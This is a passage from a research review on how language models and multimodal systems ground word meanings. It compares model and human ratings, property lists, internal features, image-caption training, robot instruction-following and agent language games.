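In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) tried to give GPT-4o-mini the sensorimotor knowledge it seemed to lack. They fine-tuned the model, which means they continued its training on a small set of specialised examples, in this case words with their human ratings. They tested it on 1,572 other words, comparing distances between words in the same way as Xu and colleagues. After fine-tuning, the correlation between the model's distances and people's rose from 0.192 to 0.724.

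The improvement carried over to words and ratings that were not in the training data. A model trained on Dutch ratings reached 0.577 on the English words. Its match with people on movement also rose, from 0.105 to 0.345, even though the Dutch ratings covered only the senses. But when the researchers presented the training material as questions and answers instead of ratings, the model hardly improved at rating words.

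GPT-4o-mini may already have had much of the information, and training on a few thousand numbers may have taught it what the researchers were asking for rather than given it the experience it was missing. Before training, its ratings for sight had a correlation of −0.08 with people's. A model that can process photographs presumably had some idea that people see mountains more than they see justice, so the near-zero correlation probably reflects how it understood the question. The failure of the question-and-answer training also supports this explanation, since that training contained human judgements about the senses but no practice in giving ratings.

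If this is right, the low scores in such studies, including those that Xu and colleagues report, underestimate what models have learned. But the high scores after fine-tuning are not evidence about ordinary text, because the model has been trained directly on what thousands of things are like to people. Taste improved least of the 11, reaching only 0.56. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the same bunching of ratings near zero that makes taste look easy when researchers measure squared error.

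### Rating a smell and knowing it

A future model that matched human ratings for smell perfectly would give high numbers to "coffee", "sewage" and "lavender", and a low one to "triangle". The ratings record how strongly people experience something by smelling it, not what it smells like. Someone who has never had a sense of smell could learn to give the same ratings, because people talk about the smell of coffee but not of triangles. The wording of the task makes this easy for a model, since the questions are about human beings in general.

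A harder test would be to judge which smells are alike, as in the colour comparison. Text contains some of this information too, in perfume reviews and recipes, for example. Xie and Alanwar argue that a model can recover such relations from text, but that the text does not contain what the words stand for in a person's experience, which the model can only infer from neighbouring words. The study of blind people suggests that such inference can work well where one property follows from another and fails where it does not. It should work better for the smell of an unfamiliar citrus fruit than for the smell of an unfamiliar chemical.

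Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, raise the possibility that smell and taste add little to people's knowledge of word meanings. They propose testing this by building models of single senses, such as smell or hearing, and checking which improve predictions of human behaviour. If a model of smell did not improve those predictions, a text-only model's lack of smell data would matter less for explaining how people use most words, though it would still matter for words that describe smells, such as "musty".

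None of these tests would show that a model could recognise a smell. A person who knows the smell of gas can notice a leak in a kitchen, and a text-only model cannot, however well it describes the smell. But recognising the smell is only part of what people know about gas. A household gas alarm detects a leak more reliably than most people do, yet it has no information about cookers, explosions or why people should open a window.

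## How each account deals with abstract words

People can't see, smell or touch justice. A parent can teach a child the word "chair" by pointing at a few chairs, because chairs have enough in common for the child to recognise others. To teach "justice", as *From Affordances to Abstract Words* points out, the parent has to rely on an explanation, such as "fairness in the way people are treated".

### Nothing to detect

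The word "justice" can apply to a court freeing an innocent prisoner, an employer paying the wages she owes, or a father cutting a cake into equal slices for two children. A camera would record nothing that all three scenes share and that unjust scenes lack, so a detector of the kind Harnad proposed would have nothing to pick out. Cutting the cake unequally might even be fairer if one child has already had some. "Theory" is equally hard. Someone can see the book that sets out a theory, but the same theory could appear in Braille or in another language, or only in a lecture.

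Abstract words pose no special problem for symbolic accounts. "Justice" occurs near "court" and "fair" just as "lemon" occurs near "juice", so a program can compute a vector for either word. A logician can write just(x) as easily as lemon(x). Abstract words are harder to explain for researchers who think that meaning comes from experience, and they have proposed several kinds of experience that could give these words meaning.

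### Metaphors drawn from the body

Lakoff and Johnson (1980), in *The Metaphorical Structure of the Human Conceptual System*, argued that people understand most abstract concepts through more concrete ones. English speakers talk about theories as if they were plants ("a budding theory"), children (someone "conceived" it) or food (something to "sink your teeth into"). Lakoff and Johnson held that such metaphors structure thought as well as speech. Someone who thinks of time as money can conclude that people can waste, budget or invest it. The metaphors come from regularities in experience. For instance, more is "up" because a pile gets higher as people add to it.

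Lakoff and Johnson acknowledged that each metaphor covers only part of a concept and that the parts conflict. For example, ideas can be described as people or as money, but only people have parents. Lakoff and Johnson did not explain how someone knows which parts of a metaphor apply. If theories are described as food, it makes sense to say that a person digested a theory but not that she put it in the fridge, and she cannot work this out from her knowledge of food alone. She must already know something about theories that she did not learn from the metaphor.

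The best evidence for the account concerns time. In *Time in the mind*, Casasanto and Boroditsky (2008) showed people lines of different lengths for different periods and asked them to estimate the length or the duration. People judged that longer lines had stayed on the screen for longer, but duration did not affect their estimates of length. This asymmetry fits the idea that people use space to think about time but don't use time to think about space. However, language seems to affect the connection. English speakers talk about a "long" night and Greek speakers about a "big" one. In *The long and small of it*, Casasanto, Fotakopoulou and colleagues (2026) found that this difference influences how people estimate durations even in tests that involve no language.

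Other results are much weaker. Earlier experiments had suggested that holding something heavy makes a matter seem more important, or "weightier". Rabelo, Keller and colleagues, in *No Effect of Weight on Judgments of Importance in the Moral Domain*, gave Brazilian participants heavy or light clipboards and found that the weight had no effect on their moral judgements. They also failed to reproduce two of the original experiments and found signs that journals had published mainly the positive results. In the scanner study mentioned earlier, the German word for "comprehend", which contains "grasp", did not activate motor areas either. Metaphors may well shape how people think about duration, but there is little sign that they shape how people think about "justice".

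### Emotion

Another possibility is that abstract words get part of their meaning from feelings, as concrete words do from sights and movements. On this view, what "justice" means to someone includes her relief when a court frees an innocent prisoner and her anger when it convicts an innocent person. Kousta, Vigliocco and colleagues proposed in *The representation of abstract words* that all concepts combine language with experience, but that the experience is mostly sensory and motor for concrete words and mostly emotional for abstract ones.

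Kousta and colleagues based this on an exception to the usual finding that people recognise concrete words faster than abstract ones. They chose 40 words of each kind and matched them for how easily people can picture them or think of a context for them, as well as for familiarity, length and several other properties. When 58 people decided whether strings of letters were words, they took 568 milliseconds on average for the abstract words and 590 for the concrete ones. Abstract words tend to be more emotionally positive or negative than concrete words, and people recognise emotional words quickly. In a later experiment with 774 emotionally neutral words, being abstract or concrete made no difference to how quickly people recognised a word.

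Winter (2023), in *Abstract concepts and emotion*, doubts that emotion explains much about abstract words. In the largest set of English concreteness ratings, emotional words tended to be more abstract, but this accounted for only 2.8% of the variation in concreteness. The instructions for those ratings also told people that the meaning of an abstract word depends on language, so the scale may partly have measured something else. When Winter used ratings of sensory experience instead, the pattern reversed, and words with more sensory content were more emotional. Winter also cites an experiment in which emotion sped up responses to concrete words but not to abstract ones.

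Even if abstract words were reliably more emotional, emotion would not be enough to give them their meanings. The relief that follows a fair verdict feels much like the relief of finding a lost dog, and most people have no particular feeling about theories. It is more plausible that emotion helps children learn their first abstract words. *Development of Abstract Word Knowledge* gives the example of a child who connects "love" with the feeling of being cuddled.

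### Remembered situations

Barsalou and Katja Wiemer-Hastings argued in 2005 that researchers looking for the experience behind abstract words should consider whole situations rather than single objects. A person who thinks of a lemon can concentrate on the lemon itself, but thinking of justice requires simulating a situation, such as a hearing at which two neighbours dispute a fence and a judge listens to both. The simulation includes what the people involved want, believe and do to one another. When Barsalou and Wiemer-Hastings asked people to describe concepts, they mostly mentioned objects, places and behaviour for concrete words such as "car", and states of mind and relations between people for abstract words such as "freedom".

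Harpaintner, Trumpp and Kiefer (2018), in *The Semantic Content of Abstract Concepts*, repeated this on a larger scale. They asked 60 German speakers to write down properties, situations or associations for 296 abstract nouns, with ten people responding to each noun. Two coders sorted the answers into types. For "sympathy", "hug" counts as sensorimotor, "friends" as social, "joy" as an internal state and "sun" as a verbal association. About a third of the answers were sensorimotor, another third were internal states, 26% were verbal associations and 8% were social.

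Individual words differed widely from these averages, with the share of sensorimotor answers ranging from none to 92%. In one group of 131 nouns, including "fitness" and "observation", sensorimotor answers were the most common type, at 46%. In a group of 113, including "nightmare" and "argument", internal states were the most common, at 44%, and people gave more social answers than in the other groups. In the remaining group of 42, which included "theory", about half the answers were verbal associations. An account that explains the meaning of "nightmare" may therefore not explain the meaning of "theory".

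Harpaintner and colleagues caution that such lists cannot decide between theories. Someone may write "judge" for "justice" because she is imagining a courtroom or because the two words often occur together. They also cite a brain-imaging study in which the word "convince" activated areas involved in thinking about other people's minds. This is more direct evidence, but the participants had to match the word to pictures of scenes, which would make almost anyone think of a situation.

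### Language itself

Anna Borghi and her colleagues, who call their view "words as social tools", accept that experience matters for every concept but give language a much larger role in abstract ones. In *A Future of Words*, Borghi argues that cases of an abstract concept are so varied that learners need other people to explain what connects them, and that the word then helps learners keep the cases grouped. A child would probably never group the treatment of a prisoner, a worker's wages and the division of a cake if nobody had called all three "fair". The philosopher Guy Dove has also argued that perceptual simulation is not enough and that language supplies part of the content of abstract concepts. Barsalou gives language a role too, but mainly as a quick way to reach the simulations that contain the real meaning.

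Borghi's group predicted that abstract words would involve the mouth, because people silently talk to themselves or prepare to ask for help. The review *Abstract concepts: external influences, internal constraints, and methodological issues* reports that people usually respond faster with the mouth to abstract words but not to concrete ones, and that chewing gum interferes more with abstract words. Some experiments did not find the effect, and it is still unclear whether people need the mouth to understand these words. Even a reliable effect would show only that people use speech when they think about justice, not that they got the word's meaning from speech.

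The stronger argument for this view is that the alternatives leave much unexplained, particularly about words like "theory". But accepting it means conceding part of the distributional account, which has always included the claim that people can learn meanings from how others use words. Borghi concedes only part because, in her view, the learner already has a body and a stock of concrete concepts, and gets explanations from people who can see what the learner has misunderstood. A text-only model has only the words. Still, if language supplies most of what people know about abstract words, such a model should be at less of a disadvantage with "theory" than with "lemon".

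### Asking 21 models to list properties

Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, gave the task from Harpaintner's study to 21 language models. They used English translations of 293 of the nouns and asked for four properties that came to mind "as spontaneously as possible". Each model went through the list ten times. Another language model sorted the answers into the four types, and it agreed with human coders about as often as they agreed with each other. These are the shares of each type, in per cent:

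| | People | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensorimotor | 33.7 | 31.1 | 30.4 | 35.2 |
| Internal states and emotion | 32.5 | 13.5 | 13.5 | 7.6 |
| Social | 7.8 | 10.5 | 7.8 | 9.1 |
| Verbal associations | 26.0 | 44.7 | 48.1 | 47.9 |

The models gave far more verbal associations than people and less than half as many internal states. Their average share of sensorimotor answers was similar to people's, but a model can match an average while getting individual words wrong. If people often mention emotions for "grief" and hardly ever for "theory", a model that did the opposite would have the same average. Chlapanis and colleagues therefore correlated the models' shares with people's across all the nouns, separately for each of the four types of answer, and averaged the correlations. They also estimated how well the answers of two separate groups of people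 would correlate, which sets a ceiling for the models.

The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, scored 0.38, against a ceiling of 0.97. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and the largest Gemma model scored lowest, at 0.20. The models' answers resembled one another much more than they resembled people's. In a second experiment, with a different set of 235 abstract words, the task was to give five clues that would help a partner guess the word. The best result was 0.37, against a ceiling of 0.92.

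Changing the instructions helped only a little. Asking for the first things an ordinary person would think of raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.27 to 0.34, but all three models tested did worse when asked to draw on personal memories. Two pairs of models allowed a rough test of whether learning from images helps, and in both pairs the version with images did slightly worse.

Part of the gap comes from the extra training that turns a text-prediction program into an assistant. Chlapanis and colleagues tested two models before and after this training, using the same prompt. The models scored 0.41 and 0.45 before it, and 0.37 and 0.36 after. The limit of 0.38 therefore applies to the assistants under the standard instructions, not to what a model can learn from text. But even before the extra training, the models scored far below the human ceiling and gave just as many verbal associations.

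The models also fall well short of people on concrete words, so Chlapanis and colleagues go too far in describing the gap as specific to abstract concepts. On 119 concrete words the models scored between 0.36 and 0.53, which is better than on abstract words but still far below the ceiling of 0.92. The comparison with people also has weaknesses. In the first experiment, the people responded to German words and the models to English ones. In both experiments, the same coders sorted the answers of the groups of people compared to set the ceiling, but a different coder sorted the models' answers. These differences probably lowered the models' scores somewhat, although the second experiment used English throughout and had a similar result, which suggests that translation was not the main reason for the gap.

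### Asking the same models for ratings

The models did much better when Chlapanis and colleagues asked them about the dimensions directly. For each of 751 nouns, the models rated their agreement with 14 statements, such as "I relate this word with human emotion", from 1 to 7. The statements covered the senses, movement, emotion, thought, morality, social life, space, time and quantity. The sensorimotor norms described earlier use similar questions.

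| Task | Best model | Human ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Listing four properties | 0.38 | 0.97 |
| Listing five clues | 0.37 | 0.92 |
| Rating on 14 dimensions | 0.76 | 0.87 |

Larger models did better here, with scores rising from 0.30 for the smallest Gemma model to 0.71 for the largest. The models were again weak on movement, where Gemini 3.1 Pro reached only 0.12. On the 93 nouns that appeared in both tasks, the models averaged 78% of the human ceiling for ratings and 32% for lists, so the choice of words does not explain the difference between the tasks.

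### Features inside the models

Chlapanis and colleagues also looked for this information inside two of the smaller Gemma models. They used sparse autoencoders, programs that break down a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features, only a few of which are active at a time. The search had three steps:

1. They collected 425 nouns with strong sensorimotor, emotional or social content, or with very abstract meanings, and had another model write ten sentences ending in each noun. One sentence for "surprise" described friends jumping out of the dark on someone's birthday.
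2. They removed the noun and recorded which features were active just before the gap. A feature became a candidate if it was regularly active for at least five nouns of the same type.
3. They asked the models to list properties for the 751 rated nouns, and checked whether each candidate was more active for nouns that people had rated higher on a given dimension.

For most dimensions, the best feature correlated with people's ratings at 0.6 to 0.8. Choosing the best of many candidates inflates these figures a little, but chance alone would not produce correlations this high across 751 nouns. But the features are not pure measures of the dimensions. One that tracked the sensory ratings responded mainly to food, and one that tracked the social ratings mainly to family relations.

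To test whether the features affect what a model writes, the researchers held them at a high level while the smaller model listed properties. The social feature raised the share of social answers by 14.7 percentage points, and the emotional feature raised the share of internal states by 9.4 points. The features therefore influence the answers, although the lists did not become human-like. The features also tracked people's ratings just before the model began its list, so the information was present during the task even though the model made little use of it.

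### Why lists and ratings differ

The ratings show that the models can identify words to do with emotion or other people, so the simplest explanation for the poor lists, that the models cannot identify such words, is wrong. The ratings do not show that a model has anything like the feelings these words describe, since it can learn from text that "grief" is emotional.

The lists also do not show that models fail because they lack a body. People's answers depend partly on what they think the task is for, and an assistant trained to give useful answers may tend towards definitions. The coding scheme then counts these definitions against the assistant. Its "verbal association" category includes any abstract description of the concept, so "explanation" would probably count as a verbal association of "theory", although it is closer to the word's meaning than "laboratory" or "curiosity".

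People's lists are not a direct record of their concepts either. *The semantic richness of abstract concepts* warns that some parts of a concept are hard to put into words and others especially easy to mention. People may also list things they would not rate highly, or leave out things they would. It would help to know how well people's ratings of these nouns predict their own lists. If the two are only loosely related, some of the drop from 0.76 to 0.38 reflects the difference between the tasks, but if they are closely related, the models are leaving out something they could have used.

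## What changes when text is combined with perception and action

Most people learn words from both experience and language. A child might hear "lemon" while someone squeezes one over her fish, and later read the word in a recipe with no lemon in sight. A theory of word learning therefore has to explain how the two sources combine, and engineers who add cameras or robot arms to a language model face the same question.

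### Experience as a second source of statistics

Davis and Yee argue that text and sensorimotor experience supply the same kind of data. Yellow peel occurs with a sour taste much as the word "lemon" occurs with "juice", and a learner who can pick up one regularity can pick up the other. The philosopher David Hume proposed in 1748 that sensations which often occur together become connected in the mind, so that one brings back the others. A modern version of this idea is the simple recurrent network, which Jeffrey Elman described in 1990. It predicts the next item in a sequence using a copy of its previous state, and in doing so it learns categories without labels. The items are usually words, but in principle they could be sights or sounds.

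In 2009 the psychologists Andrews, Vigliocco and Vinson built a model that learned from both sources. Its text came from a large corpus. For experience, they used properties that people had listed for words, such as "yellow" and "sour" for "lemon". The model looked for hidden patterns, each with its own typical contexts and typical properties. It could then estimate properties that nobody had listed for a word:

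P(property | word) = sum over patterns of P(property | pattern) × P(pattern | word)

Suppose the model has property data for "lemon" and "lime" but only recipe text for "yuzu". Based on the contexts in which "yuzu" appears, the model assigns it 90% to a citrus pattern and 10% to a soft-drink pattern. If the probability of being sour is 0.8 for the first pattern and 0.1 for the second, the model gives yuzu a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73 of being sour. This prediction requires both sources, because the experience data contain nothing about yuzu and the text data show only which words "yuzu" resembles. The joint model predicts how a yuzu tastes much as Harnad's learner knows what a zebra looks like from "horse" and "stripes", except that the model doesn't need a definition.

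The joint model also matched human data, such as word associations, better than models that learned from one source. However, it learned from "experience" that people had already put into written words.

Max Louwerse's symbol interdependency hypothesis holds that language has come to encode many perceptual relations, so people can often use the relations between words as a shortcut. For example, people judge more quickly that "attic" and "basement" are related when "attic" is the upper word on the screen. They may be simulating a house, or they may be relying on the order in which the words usually occur, since people tend to mention attics before basements. The hypothesis predicts that text statistics matter most in quick judgements about words, and simulation in slower or more detailed ones. In 2010 Louwerse and Jeuniaux found roughly this pattern. Word order in text predicted response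 times better when people judged whether words were related, and physical position predicted them better when people judged pictures or how the items were arranged.

Davis and Yee object that such theories still treat language and experience as separate sources of meaning. Hearing "coffee" is an experience, and it often happens in a room that smells of coffee. The objection is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because an experimenter can no longer ask how much each source contributed. Researchers can still ask this about computer models, because they decide what goes into them.

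### Matching pictures with captions

The usual way to connect a language model with images is contrastive training. CLIP, an influential model of this type, learned from 400 million pictures with captions. It has two parts, one that turns a picture into a vector and one that turns a caption into a vector of the same length. Training repeats four steps:

1. Take a batch of pictures and their captions.
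2. Compute a vector for each picture and each caption.
3. Compute the cosine between every picture and every caption in the batch.
4. Adjust both parts so that each picture's cosine with its own caption rises compared with the others.

If sᵢⱼ is the cosine between picture i and caption j, the program converts the cosines into a probability that picture i belongs with its own caption:

P(correct caption) = e^(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ e^(sᵢⱼ/τ)

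The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. The number τ controls how much small differences between cosines matter. Suppose a photograph of a lemon has a cosine of 0.8 with "a lemon on a plate", 0.2 with "a dog in a park" and 0.1 with "a red bus", and τ is 0.2. The correct caption then gets a probability of about 0.93, and the loss is about 0.08. If all three cosines were equal, as they might be before training, the probability would be 1/3 and the loss 1.10. CLIP also does the calculation from captions to pictures.

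The model only has to distinguish each caption from the others in the batch. A patch of yellow is enough to tell the lemon from the dog and the bus, and the model needs a more specific feature only when the batch also includes "a banana on a plate". Harnad's detectors have the same limitation.

In 2024 Vong and colleagues tested how much this kind of learning can achieve with one child's experience. They trained a contrastive model on recordings from a camera that the child wore from time to time between the ages of 6 and 25 months. Xie and Alanwar report that the model learned which words go with which things from 61 hours of recordings, and could apply the words to new examples. Given a word and four pictures, it chose correctly about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. If the child was awake for 12 hours a day, the recordings covered less than 1% of the child's waking time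 over those months.

The result is good evidence that a general method can learn from realistic data to connect common nouns with objects. It is weaker evidence about how children learn these connections. The researchers gave the model written transcripts, whereas a child has to find the words in a stream of sound. The model also benefited because a child had turned towards things, picked them up and held them in front of the camera, although it did none of this itself.

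Still pictures are also poor evidence about verbs. Ma, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Words by Simulating Worlds*, object that most work on visual grounding treats language as a mapping from words to what is visible. Nobody can learn the verb "open" from one picture of an open door, because the word describes a change. They trained a model on examples that each contained a picture taken before an action, a sentence describing the action and a picture taken after it. The model sometimes had to predict the sentence from the two pictures, and sometimes one of the pictures from the other picture and the sentence.

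Predicting pictures helped the model learn verbs more than nouns, especially verbs for results, such as "slice" and "fill", and less so verbs for a manner of moving. The benefit also depended on how much language training the model received. On new combinations of verb and object, a model that only predicted sentences had an average surprisal of 8.53 bits for the verb. This fell to 8.05 bits when the model had to predict a picture instead in half the examples, which makes the right verb about 1.4 times as probable, but rose to 8.61 bits when it had to do so in two thirds of them.

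The difference between the two kinds of verb is probably due more to the pictures than to the verbs, since two still images show the result of an action but hide most of the movement. Also, these results come from data in which an image generator made the second picture from a written instruction, so the model was partly learning how another program, itself trained on language, illustrates verbs.

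### How a link forms inside a model

A model may answer a question about a picture correctly without using the picture, so researchers have looked inside models for the link between word and scene. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, followed this link as it formed during training. They used transcripts of conversations with young children in which the transcribers also described the scene, such as a child taking a book from her mother. The model had separate codes for "book" in a scene description and "book" in speech. Nothing in the codes showed that the two were related, so the model had to learn the connection.

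The test compared a matching context with a mismatching one. In the first, the scene description says that a child asked for a new book, and the child then says "I love this". In the second, the description mentions a toy instead. The researchers measured the surprisal of the spoken word "book" in both:

gain = surprisal after a mismatching scene − surprisal after a matching scene

If the model gives "book" a probability of 1/64 after the toy and 1/8 after the book, the surprisals are 6 and 3 bits, a gain of 3 bits. Wu and colleagues tested 100 nouns, each in ten contexts, using the other 99 nouns as mismatches.

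The gain grew steadily as transformers trained. Early in training, it was larger for words whose two forms often occurred in the same stretch of text. This relation later weakened while the gain kept growing, so co-occurrence does not fully explain the gain. An older type of network, which compresses everything it has processed into one running summary, showed almost no gain.

In a 12-layer transformer, the link was strongest in layers 7 to 9. Each layer divides its attention among several heads, which work in parallel. Certain heads carried information from the scene word to the position just before the spoken word, where the model makes its prediction. The researchers switched these heads off and compared the result with switching off the same number of other heads. They then repeated the experiment with photographs in place of scene descriptions, using a picture-processing network that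 had never learned from text. These are the average surprisals of the target word late in training:

| Scene given as | All heads on | Random heads off | Linking heads off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written description | 4.77 | 4.76 | 5.62 |
| Photograph | 7.69 | 7.87 | 8.40 |

Switching off the linking heads clearly made the word harder to predict, so the model was using them. Wu and colleagues consider this closer to what Harnad meant by grounding than a correlation between words and pictures. The claim is doubtful for the first version of the experiment, where the "scene" is text and the heads connect one symbol with another. They acknowledge that this version can be viewed as a study of how models bind symbols together. The objection doesn't apply to the version with photographs, though the gain there was smaller.

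Images can also affect how a model processes text when there is no picture to look at. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, computed the average difference between a model's vectors for text and its vectors for images. This difference defines a direction v, scaled to length 1. They then removed that direction from each vector h while the model worked on written problems:

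new h = h − (h · v) v

For example, if h is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), the new vector is (0, 4).

Removing this direction from a model called Chameleon-7B cut accuracy by 27.6 percentage points on a task that involves following written instructions for moving around a grid. Accuracy rose by 5.6 points on a task that involves judging whether expressions built from "and", "or" and "not" are true. Removing random directions did not have this effect, and neither did removing the same direction from a comparable text-only model, which lost only 2 points. Across models, accuracy also fell on written problems about mental rotation and paper folding.

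This resembles the weak thesis about simulation in people, but Zhang and colleagues do not claim that the models form anything like a mental image. In the Qwen family, the text-only models already depended on a similar direction, and learning from images only strengthened it, so text alone can evidently give a model some of this spatial structure.

### Models trained apart

If a model trained only on text and another trained only on pictures arrange things in the same way, much of what perception provides might be available from either source. Researchers test whether they do by giving captions to the first model and the matching photographs to the second. They then compare the distances between items in one model with those in the other, as in the studies of colour words.

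Xie and Alanwar cite evidence that as vision and language models get larger, they measure distances between items in more similar ways. Huh and colleagues, who proposed in 2024 that models are converging on a shared representation of reality, also found this trend. But the best agreement they reported between a language model and a vision model was about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They did not know whether this was strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement.

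Evidence from people suggests that pictures and sentences can lead to a similar arrangement. In *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* (2025), people arranged photographs and their captions by similarity in separate sessions at least a week apart, and the two arrangements were similar. *Modeling the language cortex with form-independent and enriched representations of sentence meaning* (2025) used models to predict activity in the brain's language areas as people read captions. Vectors that vision models produced from the photographs alone predicted this activity only slightly less well than vectors from language models. For sentences without a photograph, the researchers generated several pictures per sentence and averaged their vectors, and using more pictures improved the predictions. The generated pictures are weaker evidence because the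 program that made them was trained on captions.

One explanation for the convergence between text models and image models is that both learn about the same world. Another is that people choose what to photograph and what to write about, so both kinds of data reflect human interests. Neither explanation implies that a text-only model has any connection to pictures. Someone with both models could try to pair words with images by matching the way each model arranges its representations, but a text-only model has only its own representations to work with.

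### Picture-matching tests for models

In *Do Multimodal Large Language Models and Humans Ground Language Similarly?*, Jones, Bergen and Trott (2024) gave multimodal models the picture-matching tests that psychologists had used to look for simulation in people, such as the one with the eagle's spread or folded wings. They measured whether a model's vector for a sentence was closer to its vector for the matching picture than to its vector for the mismatching one. They tested shape, colour, orientation, apparent size and the volume of sounds.

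Their main model was ImageBind, which builds on CLIP and also handles sound. To find out where it failed, they wrote plain descriptions of each feature, such as "the nail was horizontal". They compared these descriptions with the pictures or sounds, and with the original sentences. The table shows where ImageBind reliably favoured the match:

| Feature | Sentence and picture or sound | Description and picture or sound | Sentence and description |
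|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | yes | yes | yes |
| Colour | yes | yes | no |
| Orientation | no | yes | no |
| Size | no | no | no |
| Volume | no | no | no |

ImageBind could tell a horizontal nail from a vertical one when the description included the orientation, but it could not infer from "He hammered the nail into the wall" that the nail was horizontal. It failed on size and loudness even when the description was explicit. This may be because captions seldom depend on how far away a bottle is or how loud a baby sounds, so contrastive training does little to make the model represent these features.

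Jones and colleagues also used the models to predict human response times from earlier experiments, in which people took an average of 47 milliseconds longer when the picture or sound did not match the sentence. ImageBind's similarity scores predicted response times for shape, but the times still differed between matches and mismatches after the researchers accounted for those scores. GPT-2, a text-only model, did not distinguish matches from mismatches on any feature and did not predict response times. Jones and colleagues conclude that feedback from images helps a model detect what sentences imply, and that this supports embodied theories of the human mind.

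That conclusion is stronger than the data support. The difference between ImageBind and GPT-2 was not statistically significant when sentences were compared with descriptions. GPT-2 also learned to predict the next word rather than to summarise a whole sentence in one vector, although a check with BERT gave similar results. And the pattern for shape and orientation is not clearly different from the human one, since the effect of shape has also held up better than the effect of orientation in people.

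The models compared also differ in how closely they combine words and pictures. CLIP processes them separately until the end, while ViLT processes them together from the start. ViLT predicted response times for shape better than CLIP, even though it learned from about 4 million captioned pictures and CLIP learned from 400 million. ViLT's result might mean that people also combine the two closely, but BridgeTower, which also lets words and pictures influence each other during processing, did worse than CLIP.

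More recent models still have trouble using what they have learned from images. *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 30 models on knowledge about the senses. Models that had learned from images did no better than text-only ones. The models also did worse on vision than on the other senses, which is the opposite of what one would expect if images had filled a gap in their knowledge. This makes it less certain that images explain why GPT-4's word ratings were closer to people's than GPT-3.5's were.

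Xie and Alanwar found that words can also make models less likely to answer from what a picture shows. They recoloured objects in photographs, such as a banana made purple, and asked six models either "What color is the banana inside the box?" or "What color is the object inside the box?" The models gave the colour in the picture 64% to 79% of the time. Naming the banana lowered the probability of that answer by 4 to 9 percentage points. In another test, a picture showed a marker on a ruler and a sentence gave a range for its position. Between 39% and 78% of the answers were the midpoint of that range.

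### Robots that ignore their instructions

A robot that acts on spoken or written commands seems to need to connect words to things. In September 2026, Xie and Alanwar tested this by giving simulated robots instructions that conflicted with what the scene suggested. Each robot ran a policy, a program that turns camera images and an instruction into movements.

The policies had learned from two contrasting sets of tasks, among others. In the first set, one scene allowed ten different tasks, so only the instruction showed which one to do. In the second, each task had its own arrangement of objects, so the layout gave the task away. The researchers kept the scene the same but swapped in the instruction for another task that was possible there. These are the shares of attempts in which the policy did what the new instruction asked:

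| Policy | Only the instruction identifies the task | The layout identifies the task |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97% | 0–1% |
| π0.5 | 97% | 28% |

In the second set of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did the task that usually went with the layout, even when the instruction clearly named another object in view. It succeeded just as often when the instruction was gibberish. The policy could follow instructions, since a single version trained on all the tasks followed them 98% of the time in the first set, though never in the second. The instruction had some effect on π0.5, but when it conflicted with the layout, π0.5 completed neither task 42% of the time.

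This happened because both policies learned by imitating successful demonstrations, and in the second set a policy could imitate them perfectly by recognising the layout. Connecting the word for an object with the object would not have reduced its errors any further. A camera and an arm make such a connection possible, but a learner that can succeed without it may never form it.

An experiment by Xie and Alanwar complicates this account. They retrained a policy on the first set of tasks with a coloured square in the corner of every image. The colour identified the task, so the policy could have learned to ignore the instruction. When the square and the instruction conflicted, it still followed the instruction 92% of the time, compared with 93% for a policy trained without the squares. The policy could already use language before retraining, and language was enough to do the tasks, so it never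 learned what the squares meant. When either of two cues is enough for a task, a model is more likely to rely on the one it can already use.

Even the policy that reached 97% could have learned to treat each sentence as a label for one of ten practised movements, without knowing which part of the sentence stood for the bowl and which for the stove. A paraphrase worked as well as the original instruction, but keeping only the main words reduced the figure to 74%. Xie and Alanwar cite another study in which policies failed to follow instructions with a new meaning in a familiar layout.

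Robots can also act without any words. V-JEPA 2 learned from over a million hours of video and less than 62 hours of unlabelled recordings of robots. It could then use robot arms in two laboratories to pick up and place objects, succeeding 65% to 80% of the time depending on the object.

### Words that agents invent

A connection between words and sensors is more likely to form when nothing else will do. Since the 1990s, Luc Steels and others have studied this with language games, in which artificial agents have to agree on names for what they perceive. A typical round goes like this:

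1. Two agents observe the same set of things, and one of them picks a thing to talk about.
2. The speaker uses a word that it associates with the thing's features, or invents one if it has none.
3. The listener guesses which thing the speaker means.
4. If the guess is right, both agents strengthen the link between the word and those features. If it is wrong, they weaken or change the link.

After many rounds between different pairs, a whole population can settle on the same words without anyone in charge.

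Researchers in Brussels and Namur have extended such games to many kinds of data. *Decentralised Emergence of Robust and Adaptive Linguistic Conventions* (Botoko Ekila, Nevens and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that lets agents refer to whatever they observe in their environment. A larger study from the same two universities appeared in October 2026. According to a Chinese newspaper report, *没有人类教授语言，没有预设交流规则，AI智能体可自发形成一套词汇体系* (张, 2026), the agents started with no words and no fixed code, and developed shared vocabularies on 37 datasets, including the chemistry of wines, NASA's measurements of planets around other stars, and pictures of birds and faces. They changed both the words and the concepts behind them depending on whether communication succeeded.

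Human words may poorly suit agents whose sensors differ from human senses. A laser scanner measures distances and an infrared sensor measures heat, and English has few words for the patterns they record. Two sensors of the same type can also give slightly different readings, so the agents need words that work despite the difference. People face a similar problem when they talk about coffee, since a barista has tasted far more of it than an occasional customer.

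Each invented word has a prototype, a typical set of sensor values, which people can look up to see how the agents use it. Falling Walls' *Breaking the Wall of Human-like Language in Machines* describes an event in Namur where primary school children played "Guess Who?" in a language that agents had invented. In *Lexical Consensus* (2026), the researchers instead supply the labels, and the agents have to learn from examples and from each other what the labels apply to. This is closer to a child's situation, because children mostly learn words that already exist.

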